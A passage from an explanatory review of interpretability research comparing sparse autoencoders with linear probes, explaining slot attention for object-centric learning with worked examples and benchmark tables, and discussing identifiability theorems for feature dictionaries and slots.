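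Kantamneni and colleagues found that latent-based probes had no average advantage even when they reduced the training data to as few as two examples, made one class much rarer than the other, or flipped up to half of the labels. Latent-based probes also did worse than ordinary linear probes on most of eight tasks where the test texts differed in style or language from the training texts. One latent recognised the phrase "living room" in English with an AUC of 0.99, but this fell to 0.64 when the texts were in French. The latent didn't fire on the French phrase at all, so its concept was apparently limited to the English phrase.

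Kantamneni and colleagues think weak baselines may explain why an earlier Anthropic report found a slight advantage for latent-based probes. Their own latent-based probes beat the standard methods on 2.2% of tasks when both used only the last token. This rose to 19.6% when the latent-based probes could use the whole text, then fell to 8.7% when the standard methods could too.

These results are only moderate evidence against the idea that latents are the network's own concepts. Kantamneni and colleagues point out that even the true units might give a probe only a small advantage. Latents also had one striking success, on a well-known set of sentences labelled as grammatical or not. Where the labels appeared to be wrong, a single latent for ungrammatical text agreed with the corrected labels more often than an ordinary probe did. The most relevant finding for counting may be that probes did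 about as well with a dictionary of 16,000 latents as with one of a million, so their accuracy gives little reason to prefer one dictionary to the other.

Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, reply that such comparisons test sparse autoencoders on the wrong task. In a probing task, the researcher supplies the concept. A latent-based probe is then at a disadvantage, because the latents are computed from the activation and can't contain more information about the concept than the activation does. In discovery, the researcher has a question, such as which concepts make people click on a headline, and wants a list of concepts as the answer, which an ordinary probe can't produce.

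In one cited case, a model had just written a line of verse ending in "grab it", and a latent-like unit for "rabbit" was already active. This suggested that the model had planned the rhyme for the next line before starting it. Few researchers would have thought to train a probe for rabbits at that point.

An unreliable latent also does less harm in discovery. Once it has led researchers to suspect that headlines about protests get more clicks, they can label the headlines themselves and check without using the latent again. Peng and colleagues acknowledge newer results in which sparse autoencoders do well on known concepts too, so the division isn't strict. Their argument is persuasive as a defence of the method, but a list of suggestions can be useful even if it has gaps and duplicates, and counting requires a list without them.

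### Why a probe can fail on new combinations

A linear probe works only if a flat boundary can separate activations with a concept from those without it. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) argues that the linear representation hypothesis doesn't guarantee such a boundary, even though it gives every concept its own direction. Under superposition, activations can be exact sums of feature directions even when no linear probe can read off the features correctly.

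The three directions at 120 degrees illustrate this. Suppose the three features have strengths z₁, z₂ and z₃ between 0 and 1, and at most two are present at a time. Researchers want to detect when z₁ is above 0.5. Their training examples combine the first feature with the second, and the second with the third, but never the first with the third.

For an activation (u, v), a probe that outputs yes when u + 0.577v is above 0.5 gets every training example right. The sum equals z₁ for the first combination and −z₃, which is never above zero, for the second. But when the first and third features appear together, the sum equals z₁ − z₃. With both at full strength, it is 0, so the probe classifies the first feature as absent. If the two strengths are independent and uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, the probe misses three quarters of the cases it should detect.

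Adding the missing combination to the training data wouldn't fix this, because no straight line gives the right answer for all the combinations:

- With z₁ = 0.6 and z₂ = 1, the activation is (0.1, 0.866), and the answer should be yes.
- With z₁ = 0.6 and z₃ = 1, it is (0.1, −0.866), and the answer should again be yes.
- With z₁ = 0.1 and nothing else present, it is (0.1, 0), and the answer should be no.

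The third point lies halfway between the other two, so any line that puts both of them on the yes side puts the third there too. The correct boundary has a corner at (0.5, 0). The activation still contains the answer, since each point in the plane matches only one set of strengths when at most two features are present. But a method has to identify which features are present before it can read their strengths, and a linear probe has no such step.

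The same problem could arise at realistic sizes. Barin-Pacela and colleagues consider a million concepts, 100 of them active at once. Ignoring constant factors, a non-linear method needs about 920 dimensions to recover them, while a linear one needs about 20,000. A typical language model has about 4,000 dimensions, which is enough for the non-linear method but far too few for the linear one.

They tested this on artificial data, where they knew the true features and could keep some combinations out of training. With up to 500 features, linear probes correctly classified 83% of examples with new combinations. Sparse coding, which searches for the best few directions for each activation, reached 92% with directions learned from the data and about 97% with the true ones. With many more features, it learned the directions badly and did worse than the linear probes. Sparse autoencoders, which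 use a single encoder pass instead of a search, had no consistent advantage over raw activations at any size.

On real activations, the differences were much smaller. Across eight text-classification tasks with Gemma 2 2B, average accuracy was 95.8% for sparse coding, 95.6% for linear probes and 94.6% for a sparse autoencoder. But these tasks used the same kinds of text for training and testing. According to Barin-Pacela and colleagues, no public benchmark of ordinary text holds out known combinations of concepts from training, so it remains unclear how often probes on real language models fail in this way.

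## How does object-centric learning separate individual objects?

Sparse autoencoders and probes identify kinds of things, so neither shows that a picture contains two identical red balls. Object-centric learning aims to give each ball its own vector, called a slot. Researchers build the slots into the network before training it, whereas they apply sparse autoencoders and probes to networks that are already trained. Success therefore shows that a network can represent objects separately, but not that ordinary networks do.

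The objects in a picture can be counted, but they have no inherent order. Mansouri, Hartford and colleagues (2023), in *Object-Centric Architectures Enable Efficient Causal Representation Learning*, describe an image of four coloured balls, two of them blue. Swapping the two blue balls changes no pixels, so nothing in the image makes one of them the first ball. This is a problem for a network that stores all the balls in one long vector, with some positions for the first ball and others for the second, because several different vectors can describe the same image. Mansouri and colleagues tested a method of this type on images with k balls. It recovered the balls' properties almost perfectly when the balls could be told apart by colour. When the colours were random, the correlation between the recovered and true properties was at most 1/k. Slots avoid the problem because they form an unordered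 set in which any slot can hold any object.

### How slots compete for patches

Most current methods use *slot attention*, which Locatello, Weissenborn and colleagues (2020) introduced in *Object-Centric Learning with Slot Attention*. An ordinary image network first turns the picture into feature vectors x₁, x₂ and so on, one for each patch, which also record where the patch is. The researcher chooses the number of slots, K. Each slot sⱼ starts as a random vector, and the method then repeats four steps, usually three times:

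1. Score every patch against every slot: rᵢⱼ = k(xᵢ) · q(sⱼ) / √D. Here k and q are learned linear maps that turn patches and slots into vectors of the same length, D.
2. Turn each patch's scores into shares that add up to 1 across the slots: aᵢⱼ = exp(rᵢⱼ) / Σₗ exp(rᵢₗ), where l runs over all the slots.
3. Compute a weighted average of the patches for each slot: uⱼ = Σᵢ aᵢⱼ v(xᵢ) / Σᵢ aᵢⱼ, where v is a third learned linear map.
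4. Update each slot from its old value and uⱼ, using a small recurrent network that is the same for every slot.

Slots compete because the second step makes each patch's shares add up to 1 across the slots, so one slot's share of a patch can grow only if another's shrinks. If the shares added up to 1 across the patches instead, as in ordinary attention, every slot could attend to the same ball.

Suppose a picture contains two identical red balls. Patches 1 and 2 show the left ball and patch 3 shows the right one. The patches are (1, −2), (1, −1) and (1, 2), where the first number is redness and the second is horizontal position. Two slots start at (0, −0.5) and (0, 0.5). To keep the arithmetic short, we leave out the learned maps and the division by √D, and replace each slot with its weighted average. Patch 1 scores 1 with the first slot and −1 with the second, so the first slot's share of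 patch 1 is e / (e + e⁻¹) ≈ 0.88.

| Round | Patch 1's share for slot 1 | Patch 2's share for slot 1 | Patch 3's share for slot 1 | New slot 1 | New slot 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.88 | 0.73 | 0.12 | (1, −1.30) | (1, 0.99) |
| 2 | 0.99 | 0.91 | 0.01 | (1, −1.50) | (1, 1.71) |
| 3 | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.00 | (1, −1.51) | (1, 1.88) |

After three rounds, the slots are equally red but have different positions, close to the centres of the two balls. If we swapped the starting values, the slots would swap balls. If both slots started with the same values, they would stay identical, which is why the method starts them at random. Without the second number, which gives position, the three patches would be indistinguishable, and competition between the slots could not separate the balls.

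### What makes a slot hold an object?

Nothing in these steps defines an object. As with a sparse autoencoder, the training signal comes from reconstruction. A decoder turns each slot separately into a full-size image ŷⱼ and a mask mⱼ, which says how much that slot contributes at each pixel. The masks add up to 1 at every pixel, and the rebuilt image is

ŷ = m₁ŷ₁ + m₂ŷ₂ + … + m_K ŷ_K

Training reduces the squared difference between ŷ and the original image, without labels. Each slot can hold only a limited amount of information. A whole ball takes only a few numbers to describe (its colour, size and position), while half of one ball plus half of another takes more, so dividing the picture by objects is an efficient way to use the slots. More precisely, according to *Bridging the Gap to Real-World Object-Centric Learning* (Seitzer, Horn and colleagues, 2022), such methods implicitly define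 objects as patterns that repeat across a dataset.

To judge the result, researchers usually compare the masks with the true outlines of the objects. The standard score is the *adjusted Rand index* (ARI), which considers every pair of pixels:

ARI = (B − E) / (½(T + P) − E)

T is the number of pairs that belong to the same true object, P is the number that share a predicted mask, and B is the number that do both. E is the value of B expected by chance, which is T × P divided by the total number of pairs. A perfect match scores 1 and a random grouping scores about 0.

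Two balls of two pixels each contain six pairs of pixels, and T is 2. A single mask over both balls gives P = 6, B = 2 and E = 2, so the ARI is 0. Keeping one ball whole but splitting the other into two masks gives P = 1, B = 1 and E = 1/3, so the ARI is 0.57.

Researchers usually compute ARI only on foreground pixels and call the result *FG-ARI*. A mask can then extend far past the edge of a ball into the background without lowering the score. *Mean best overlap* (mBO) penalises this. For each true object, it uses the predicted mask that fits best and divides the area they share by the area they cover together. The score is the average of these values across objects. Papers often give both scores as percentages.

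The first results were excellent, but they came from easy images. Locatello and colleagues reached an FG-ARI of 98.8% on computer-generated scenes with up to six simple solids, and 98.5% on a grey version. They reached 91.3% on a dataset of flat coloured shapes but only 69.4% on a version with white shapes on black, so colour helped a good deal. On a third dataset they reached 99.5%, after excluding one of five training runs because the network had divided the images into stripes.

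### From simple shapes to photographs

Seitzer and colleagues found that slot attention in this form failed on photographs, where its masks formed patterns unrelated to the contents of the image. Even on synthetic scenes with realistic scanned objects, it did about as well as dividing every image into the same regular blocks. They think it fails because it is trained to reconstruct pixels, and a network can quickly reduce the reconstruction error by getting the colours right, without grouping anything into objects.

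DINOSAUR keeps the slots but changes what they have to reconstruct. It uses DINO, an image network already trained on unlabelled images, and leaves its weights unchanged. DINO computes a feature vector for each image patch, and the slots must reconstruct those vectors instead of the pixels. Patches of the same object tend to have similar DINO features, so it is efficient to put them in the same slot. The features already partly separated objects, and a simple clustering method applied directly to them did better than the earlier slot methods.

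DINOSAUR was the first fully unsupervised slot method to work on unrestricted photographs, according to Seitzer and colleagues, but it was far from accurate. With one encoder, it reached an FG-ARI of 40.9% and an mBO of 27.9% on COCO, a collection of everyday photographs that often contain dozens of objects.

Later scores are not much higher. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Vector-Quantized Vision Foundation Models for Object-Centric Learning*, replaced the features to be rebuilt with the nearest entries from a fixed list of 4,096. Compared with their own run of DINOSAUR, this raised FG-ARI on COCO from 35.0% to 35.9% and mBO from 28.3% to 28.7%. The same method scored 88.7% and 57.0% on synthetic images of textured shapes. Liao, Jogan and colleagues (2025), in *FORLA*, combined features from four pretrained networks and reached 30.1% and 27.2% on COCO. Scores from different papers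 aren't strictly comparable, partly because some papers use different outlines for the same photographs. An mBO below 30% means that, for a typical object, the overlap between the object and its best mask is less than a third of the area they cover together, which is too inaccurate for counting the objects in a photograph.

Object-centric learning also continues to depend on pretrained features. *Mask-supervised Object-centric Representation Learning with LeJEPA* (2026) reports that models that learn both the grouping and the representation from scratch still produce groups that don't match objects. The models that group well use frozen encoders trained on millions of images.

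A further problem for counting is that a slot in a photograph may hold a kind of object instead of an individual one. Seitzer and colleagues compared a decoder that decodes each slot separately with a transformer that rebuilds the features of the whole image from all the slots together. The transformer tended to put related objects into the same slot. They measured this by computing mBO twice, once against outlines of individual objects and once against outlines that merge all objects of a class. On COCO, the separate decoder scored 27.7% for individuals and 30.9% for classes, while the transformer scored 31.6% and 39.7%. The transformer's masks were better on both measures, but they fitted all the people in an image as a group much better than each person. The choice of decoder can therefore change whether a slot represents an individual object or a class.

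### Who chooses the number of slots?

The researcher chooses the number of slots, usually by looking up how many objects the images contain. Locatello and colleagues used seven slots for scenes with at most six objects, six for at most five, and four for exactly three. The extra slot leaves room for the background. *Grouped Discrete Representation for Object-Centric Learning* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2024) uses roughly the maximum or average number of objects plus one.

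The rule leaves a lot of freedom for photographs. Seitzer and colleagues used seven slots for COCO. Zhao and colleagues used 11 in most of their 2024 experiments, but seven when they built on someone else's model, and seven again in 2025. The maximum number of units for the same photograph therefore differed by four, for reasons unrelated to its contents.

If there are too few slots, some objects have to share one, because the masks must account for every pixel. The effect of having too many depends on the images. On simple scenes, Locatello and colleagues found that spare slots stayed empty, apart from some background. The masks remained good even when they trained with seven slots on scenes of up to six objects and then used 11 slots on scenes of up to ten. For such scenes, the number of slots is an upper limit, and the number of occupied slots is a fair estimate of the number of objects.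 On more realistic images, spare slots may split objects into parts. Seitzer and colleagues saw this with the transformer decoder on scanned objects. They report that the number of slots affects whether objects stay whole, and they consider a fixed number "often inappropriate".

One remedy is to have each slot also output the probability that it holds an object, as Locatello and colleagues did when they trained slots to predict the properties of labelled objects. Counting the slots with a high probability then gives the number of objects. But this version needs labels, so people have already decided what counts as an object.

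Other methods try to adapt the number of slots without labels. *MetaSlot* (2025) aims to remove the fixed number of slots, and *When Slots Compete* (2026) merges slots. Merging requires a rule for when two slots describe the same object. Suppose the picture of two red balls had three slots, two on the left ball and one on the right. The first two should merge and the third should stay separate, even though both balls are equally red. A rule that compared only appearance would merge all three. Comparing position as well would require a cut-off distance, and whoever chose it would again influence the count.

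### One car, or a body and four wheels?

Even with perfect masks, we would still have to decide which things to count. A car is one object to someone crossing the road and several to a mechanic. Mansouri and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that what we interpret as an object often depends on a task or on a choice of hierarchy. For convenience, they assume that the objects in an image occupy separate sets of pixels, which rules out counting both a car and its wheel, since the wheel's pixels are also part of the car.

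A wheel has a clear edge, so it can be counted as an object itself or as part of a car. Frege described the same difficulty with a copse, which can also be counted as five trees. The definition of a slot doesn't settle whether it should represent a car or a car part. In practice, the number of slots, the decoder and the training images together determine the level of detail.

The scores don't settle which level counts as an object either, because they depend on the level chosen by whoever drew the true outlines. Imagine a car of 100 pixels, with a 60-pixel body and four 10-pixel wheels, next to a dog of 100 pixels. If the true outlines show the car as a whole, a method that gives each wheel its own mask has an FG-ARI of 0.70. If they show the wheels separately, the same masks score 1, and a method with a single mask for the car scores 0.70, because ARI is symmetric. A low score may therefore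 mean that a method failed to find objects or that it found them at another level.

### Have segmentation models taken over?

*Segmentation* models divide an image into regions, and the strongest ones learn from many images in which the objects are already outlined. *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* (Rubinstein, Prabhu and colleagues, 2025) compared two of them with slot methods: HQES, trained on 151,000 images, and Segment Anything (SAM), trained on 11 million. The comparison used synthetic scenes of scanned objects from two datasets, Movi-C, which has 3 to 10 objects per scene, and Movi-E, which has 11 to 23.

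| Method | Type | Movi-C, FG-ARI | Movi-C, mBO | Movi-E, FG-ARI | Movi-E, mBO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SlotDiffusion | slots | 66.9 | 43.6 | 67.6 | 26.4 |
| DINOSAUR | slots | 67.0 | 34.5 | 71.1 | 24.2 |
| FT-DINOSAUR | slots | 73.3 | 44.2 | 71.1 | 29.9 |
| HQES | segmentation | 79.3 | 65.4 | 87.2 | 63.8 |
| SAM | segmentation | 79.7 | 73.5 | 84.7 | 69.7 |

Only FT-DINOSAUR was trained on images from these datasets, and it still scored clearly lower than the segmentation models. The gap is largest for mBO in the crowded scenes, where HQES scored more than twice as high as the best slot method. Segmentation models also handle a varying number of objects without needing a new setting for each dataset.

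To turn each mask into a representation of an object, Rubinstein and colleagues cut out the masked object, put it on a grey background and passed it through an ordinary image encoder, which gives one vector per object. They tested these vectors on photographs with misleading backgrounds, such as water birds on land. The encoder alone classified 83.6% of the hardest group of bird images correctly. Accuracy rose to 92.1% with masks from FT-DINOSAUR and 96.0% with masks from HQES, but for these two results the researchers used the correct answer to pick the mask that showed the bird. When the method chose the mask itself, accuracy fell to 83.8% and 86.8%, respectively. Rubinstein and colleagues conclude that the goal of obtaining separate object representations "has been largely achieved" and that choosing the relevant object is now the harder problem.

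Zhao and colleagues (2025) make a point about segmentation models trained without labels that could serve as a reply. Such models output only masks, while slots also represent the objects in a form that other networks can use to predict how a scene will develop. This is partly convincing, but the cut-out method already turns masks into vectors, though clumsily. And *Beyond the Encoder* (2026) looks for object representations inside segmentation models, and finding them would make the cutting-out unnecessary.

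For counting, it matters more that HQES and SAM learned from existing outlines. Their success shows that a network can reproduce a division into objects that it has been taught, but it doesn't show that the division would emerge without teaching. Rubinstein and colleagues see no reason to insist on learning without labels, and note that infants also have more than still images to go on, such as motion and depth. That seems right if the aim is a useful system. If the aim is to find out whether objects are natural units for a network, the supervision takes away most of the evidence. (Slot methods aren't innocent here either, given how researchers choose K.)

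### Attributes inside slots

A slot separates one object from another but doesn't show which properties the object has. Under the linear representation hypothesis, the properties can be identified but not matched to objects, because a scene with a red cube and a blue ball is represented as red + cube + blue + ball, the same sum as for a blue cube and a red ball. Applying the hypothesis to each slot separately would solve both problems, since one slot would hold red + cube and the other blue + ball.

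Gandhi, Giri and colleagues (2026), in *LINSLOT*, try this. They assume that a slot is a sum with one term for each attribute:

s = f₁(c₁) + f₂(c₂) + … + fₘ(cₘ) + b

Here c₁ might be the object's colour and c₂ its shape. Each function fⱼ turns an attribute into a vector with as many entries as the slot, and b is a fixed vector. If this is right, changing an object from red to blue should add the same vector to its slot, whatever the object. For example, subtracting a red cube's slot from that of an otherwise identical blue cube should give the same vector as subtracting a red ball's slot from that of an otherwise identical blue ball.

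To test this, they made pairs of images in which one attribute of one object changes, and then a second pair with the same change to an object in a different scene. The cosine similarity between steps was 0.56 to 0.75 for the same change and 0.15 to 0.22 for different changes, on three datasets of simple rendered shapes using existing slot methods. They also added the step for one change to another object's slot and decoded it, and the object changed as expected.

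Gandhi and colleagues take this as evidence that slots are linear. It supports a linear tendency more than the exact formula. The formula predicts an angle near zero apart from noise, but similarities of 0.56 to 0.75 correspond to angles of roughly 40 to 55 degrees. On Movi-C, which uses scanned objects, the similarity was only 0.22 for the same change, compared with 0.10 for different changes. Gandhi and colleagues attribute the low similarity to slots that covered too much or too little of an object. If so, errors in separating objects also affect how slots represent the objects' attributes.

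Gandhi and colleagues' own method, LinSlot, finds attributes by applying the idea of slot attention within each slot. It projects each slot onto a set of learned directions, and a fixed number of vectors called *blocks* compete for those projections, so that ideally one block ends up with colour and another with shape. A sparse autoencoder could give a different count, because it might have one latent for red and another for blue, with nothing to show that both are colours. It also assumes that most features are absent from any one input, whereas every object has some colour and some shape. LinSlot separates attributes on the simple datasets at least about as well as earlier methods, but it doesn't represent the background, the lighting or the style of a picture. Gandhi and colleagues also prove that the blocks are unique under certain assumptions, but only when the slots are given.

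The number of attributes is again a choice. In their 2024 paper, Zhao and colleagues build lists of 4,096 attribute combinations in several ways, including from two groups of 64 attributes, four groups of eight and 12 groups of two. These use 128, 32 and 24 attributes respectively.

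## When do the data allow only one division into units?

Two researchers may describe the same objects with different lists of attributes, and both lists may reconstruct the objects well. More data can show which list is right only if the units are identifiable, meaning that the data and the assumptions together allow only one list. Researchers have proved that sparse dictionaries and slots can both be identifiable, but the proofs rely on strong assumptions.

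### Three directions in a plane

The directions a₁, a₂ and a₃ from the earlier example are 120 degrees apart in a plane. If only one feature is ever active at a time, every activation lies on one of three rays from the origin. A dictionary of three directions that uses one per activation must have one direction along each ray, so only one such dictionary exists.

If any two features can be active together, the activations spread over the whole plane. If we turn all three directions by 20 degrees, every point in the plane still lies between two neighbouring directions, so some combination of those two reproduces it exactly. The turned dictionary therefore fits as well as the original, as does any other set of three directions with every gap between neighbours less than 180 degrees.

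The density of activations in the plane doesn't always help. Suppose each pair of features is equally common, and the two strengths vary independently, with every value between 0 and 1 equally likely. The activations from each pair then fill a rhombus evenly, and the three rhombuses make up a regular hexagon. The opposite directions, −a₁, −a₂ and −a₃, would fill the same hexagon just as evenly, so no amount of data could show which dictionary is right. Yet the two dictionaries can count different numbers of features in the same activation. The activation (1, 0) is one feature at full strength in the original dictionary but two features in the opposite one, because −a₂ − a₃ is also (1, 0).

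Barin-Pacela and colleagues distinguish *code identifiability* from *dictionary identifiability*. The code is identifiable if someone who already has the dictionary can work out which features are active and how strongly. The dictionary is identifiable if the activations determine it. A sparse autoencoder has to find both the dictionary and the code. In the hexagon, the code is identifiable as long as at most two features are active and no strength is negative, but the dictionary isn't.

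### A theory of atomic features

In their theory of atomic features, Peng and colleagues work out when the dictionary is unique. Their one postulate is a strict version of the linear representation hypothesis. For every possible input, the activation must exactly equal a sum of M feature directions of length one, each multiplied by its strength. At most K of the strengths can be above zero, and none can be below it. They call the M features *atoms*.

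The directions must also satisfy a *restricted isometry* condition, which keeps different codes from producing the same activation. For any two codes with at most K active features each, the distance between their activations must be at least γ times the distance between the codes, where γ is a fixed number between 0 and 1. Formally, ‖Av‖ ≥ γ‖v‖ for every v with at most 2K non-zero entries, where the columns of the matrix A are the directions. The limit is 2K because v represents the difference between two codes, each with up to K active features.

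The three directions in the plane meet this condition for K = 1, with γ of about 0.71. They fail it for K = 2, because a₁ + a₂ + a₃ = 0. More generally, K can be at most half the number of dimensions, so no dictionary with two active features can meet the condition in a plane.

The last assumption, *richness*, requires varied inputs. Every set of K atoms must occur together, and their strengths must vary enough that no finite number of flat slices through the origin covers all the combinations that occur. For K = 2 the slices are lines, so the two strengths must occur in infinitely many different ratios.

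Now suppose a rival dictionary has m directions, uses at most k of them at a time, satisfies the restricted isometry condition and reproduces every activation exactly. Theorem 1 restricts it in three ways:

- k can't be smaller than K.
- If m = M and k = K, the rival is the original dictionary in a different order.
- If m is smaller than M, then k is at least 2K.

Earlier theorems covered only alternative dictionaries with the same m and k. The extension lets us define the number of features independently of a researcher's settings. We take the smallest k with which any dictionary fits the data exactly, then the smallest m that works with that k. Under the assumptions, these are K and M, and only one dictionary fits exactly with both.

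Peng and colleagues use an example to show why a smaller dictionary can need more active directions to describe some inputs. Suppose you always see a tree beside a pavement and invent a single word for the combination. To describe a tree alone, you would then need two words, that one and another for "no pavement". They also prove a stronger bound that holds for almost every choice of directions. If a million directions share 4,096 dimensions, a dictionary only a tenth smaller would need at least 411 active directions on some inputs.

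### Why the dictionary is unique

The proof begins with one set of K atoms. The rival has only finitely many sets of k directions to describe the activations from those atoms. If each set spanned only part of the atoms' space, finitely many such parts would contain all of these activations, which would contradict the richness condition. So a single set of k directions must span the whole space of the K atoms, and k can't be smaller than K.

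When the two dictionaries have the same size and sparsity, the span of any K atoms must also be the span of K rival directions. If two sets of K atoms share only atom 1, their spans meet only along a₁. The matching rival spans must meet along the same line, so a₁ is also a rival direction. Repeating this for every atom recovers the whole dictionary.

For smaller rivals, Peng and colleagues link each atom to the rival directions that add up to it. They show that if k is below 2K, every group of atoms has links to at least as many directions as it has members. A classical result, Hall's theorem, then lets each atom claim a direction of its own, so the rival can't be smaller after all. (They used AI to prove the theorems in their final form, after proving restricted versions themselves, and provide checks in Lean, a system for verifying proofs.)

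### What the assumptions leave out

The imaginary network with three colours and three shapes shows how much the theory depends on richness. One list had six entries and used two per picture, while the other had nine entries, such as "blue square", and used one. If every colour and shape always appears at the same strength, the list of nine satisfies all the assumptions with K = 1. The list of six is smaller but needs exactly twice as many entries per picture, which Theorem 1 permits. Under the theory, the network would therefore have nine atoms, including "blue square", although "blue square" plainly divides into blue and square.

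If the strengths of colour and shape varied independently, one entry per picture would no longer be enough, so the list of nine would fail. But the theorem still wouldn't apply to the list of six, which wouldn't be rich because red and green never occur together. Real features often exclude each other too. For example, a text can't be entirely in capitals and entirely in lower case. Richness also strictly fails for any language model with a limited input length, because finitely many inputs can't produce infinitely many ratios. Ignoring that limit is a forgivable idealisation, but incompatible features seem to be a more serious problem.

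The postulate is also demanding because it requires the sum to be exact for every input. The dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4 left substantial reconstruction errors, which could come from missing atoms or from activations that aren't sums of this kind. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that Theorem 1 doesn't prove that atoms exist. They add that one might take such a strong conclusion as evidence against the linear representation hypothesis.

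### Dictionaries that are too small

Real sparse autoencoders probably have too few latents for all the atoms, and they only approximate the activations in their training data. Theorem 2, which Peng and colleagues call the *recovery principle*, covers this case for a dictionary with m directions, fewer than M, whose average squared error is within a constant factor of the best possible for that size.

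Let pᵢ be the share of inputs on which atom i is active. Let T(m), the *tail*, be the sum of these shares over all atoms except the m most frequent. It is the average number of active atoms per input that are too rare to make the top m. The dictionary recovers every atom for which

pᵢ ≥ C × T(m)

where C doesn't depend on m or M. Recovering an atom means that one of the learned directions is nearly the same as the atom's, and that the corresponding latent fires on nearly the same inputs. As the dictionary grows, the tail shrinks and the guarantee reaches rarer atoms. Atoms that have qualified continue to qualify. This would explain how different dictionaries could share some units and differ in others, even if the network had a single true list.

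If the frequencies fall as 1/i², the tenth atom is a hundredth as common as the first, and the tail of atoms beyond the m-th has a combined frequency of about 1/m of the first atom's. If C were 1, a dictionary of 10,000 directions would be certain to recover the 100 most frequent atoms, and one of 40,000 the 200 most frequent. The guaranteed share of the dictionary therefore shrinks as the dictionary grows. If frequencies fall more slowly than 1/i, the theorem gives no useful guarantee, because the tail stays too heavy.

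The proof compares the learned dictionary with a simple one that keeps only the m most frequent atoms. The simple dictionary's average squared error is at most K × T(m), so the learned one's can't be much higher. If atom i is common enough, most sets of atoms that include it must therefore have small errors. For each such set, the proof finds K learned directions that span nearly the same space. The learned dictionary could otherwise use different directions in different parts of that space, but restricted isometry prevents this. It forces similar activations to have similar codes, so the proof can restrict attention to a small region where the same K directions are always active. Comparing sets that share only atom i then isolates a single learned direction.

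However, C grows enormously with K, although it doesn't depend on the size of the dictionary. With only eight active atoms and γ = ½, the formulas in the proof make C greater than 10²⁰⁰. No atom could be that many times more frequent than the tail of a realistic dictionary, so the theorem shows that recovery must eventually happen but gives no useful estimate of when. Actual recovery may be far better than the theorem guarantees. Peng and colleagues call the guarantee fairly weak, and in their simulations with known atoms, sparse autoencoders recovered a much larger share.

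Theorem 2 also assumes that every input has exactly K active atoms and that the researcher has set k to the same number. But a short headline and a long legal contract are unlikely to contain equally many features. If k is too large, more than one dictionary can fit the data, even in the simplest case. When the activations lie on three rays, a dictionary with k = 1 must have directions that match the rays, but with k = 2 any rotation of those three directions also fits the activations perfectly. The simulations suggest that k only has to be reasonably close to K.

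The learned dictionary must also satisfy restricted isometry, which ordinary training doesn't enforce. If the directions of two latents have a cosine similarity of 0.98, γ is at most 0.14, which makes C even larger. Real dictionaries contain clusters of similar latents, so the theorem is hard to apply to them.

### Features that always occur together

If two features are always active together, no method is guaranteed to separate them. If their strengths also rise and fall together, a single direction can represent both. If their strengths vary independently, the activations determine the plane that contains the two directions, but any other two directions in that plane can also represent the activations, provided that the original pair lies between them.

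Theorem 2 excludes this by requiring that whenever one atom is active, any other atom is absent with at least some fixed probability ρ. When ρ is small, C grows roughly in proportion to 1/ρ. If an atom is absent in only one in 1,000 of the cases where another is active, instead of one in ten, atoms may need to be 100 times more frequent for the guarantee to hold.

Many ordinary concepts break this rule because one implies another. For example, every text about dogs is also about animals. Peng and colleagues prove a separate version, Theorem 3, for families of a parent and two children. They assume that exactly one child is active whenever the parent is, and that each child has a reasonable chance of being the active one. A dictionary of size m then recovers all three members of a family if the parent is more frequent than a constant times the tail, which now contains every family beyond the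 m/3 most frequent.

In this version, recovery means only that the latents fire on the right inputs. The directions remain ambiguous, because for any λ above zero,

z₁a₁ + z₂a₂ = (z₁ + λz₂)a₁ + z₂(a₂ − λa₁)

Suppose an activation contains the direction a₁, for "animal", with strength 1 and the direction a₂, for "dog", with strength 0.5. With λ = 1, the same activation is 1.5 times "animal" plus 0.5 times "dog minus animal". Both descriptions have two units, and each unit fires on the same texts in both, but the second unit's direction is different.

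Theorem 3 assumes that each concept belongs to only one family and that whenever a parent concept is present, so is one of its children. Concepts in language can violate both assumptions. "French football club" implies both France and football, so it would need two parents, and a text can be about animals without being about any particular kind. The theorem shows that a hierarchy needn't prevent recovery, but it doesn't cover hierarchies like these.

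### Why training can miss a unique answer

Even if only one dictionary is best, training may not find it. The recovery principle assumes that the learned dictionary's error is close to the lowest possible, and training a sparse autoencoder does not guarantee this.

One possible obstacle is the encoder, which guesses the code in a single pass where sparse coding would search for it. Given a dictionary, sparse coding looks for the strengths that minimise

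½‖x − x̂‖² + λ(|z₁| + |z₂| + … + |zₘ|)

by starting from zero and improving the code in small steps. In the three-direction example, an encoder that used the true directions gave two full-strength features the code (0.5, 0.5, 0). If we leave out the penalty and use a step size of one, the first step of sparse coding gives the same answer. The next step compares the reconstruction with the activation and raises the code to (0.75, 0.75, 0), then (0.875, 0.875, 0), and so on towards the correct (1, 1, 0). The encoder has no second step.

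Barin-Pacela and colleagues call the resulting loss of accuracy the *amortisation gap*. They used artificial data with known features to test whether this gap explains the failures of sparse autoencoders. They measured recovery by the average correlation between the true and recovered feature strengths, which is 1 when the features match apart from order and scale.

When given the true dictionary, sparse coding worked well at every size up to 10,000 features, though the paper gives the lowest correlation as 0.95 in one place and 0.83 in another. When sparse coding also had to learn the dictionary, the correlation fell to about 0.3 at 10,000 features. So the activations still contained the information, but the method couldn't find the right directions.

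They then took trained sparse autoencoders, kept their dictionaries fixed and replaced their encoders with sparse coding, starting the search either from zero or from the original encoder's output. Neither version meaningfully improved recovery, because many of the learned directions were substantially wrong and better inference doesn't correct them.

More data helped sparse coding but not sparse autoencoders. With 100 features in 47 dimensions and ten features active at once, sparse coding's correlation rose from about 0.5 to about 0.98 once it had 1,000 training examples. Sparse autoencoders didn't catch up at any amount of data tested. With 5,000 features, however, sparse coding learned directions with a cosine similarity of only about 0.25 to the true ones, and it recovered the features about as poorly as sparse autoencoders did.

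Barin-Pacela and colleagues conclude that learning the dictionary is the main difficulty. The evidence for this is good on artificial data, but it doesn't completely rule out the encoder as a cause. A sparse autoencoder learns its dictionary and encoder together, so a poor encoder may have produced a worse dictionary during training, and replacing the encoder afterwards wouldn't fix that. Nobody can repeat the test on a real language model, because the true dictionary is unknown.

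### When slots are identifiable

In *Provably Learning Object-Centric Representations*, Brady, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) proved that, under certain conditions, only one way of dividing a scene between a network's slots works perfectly. They believe this is the first such proof.

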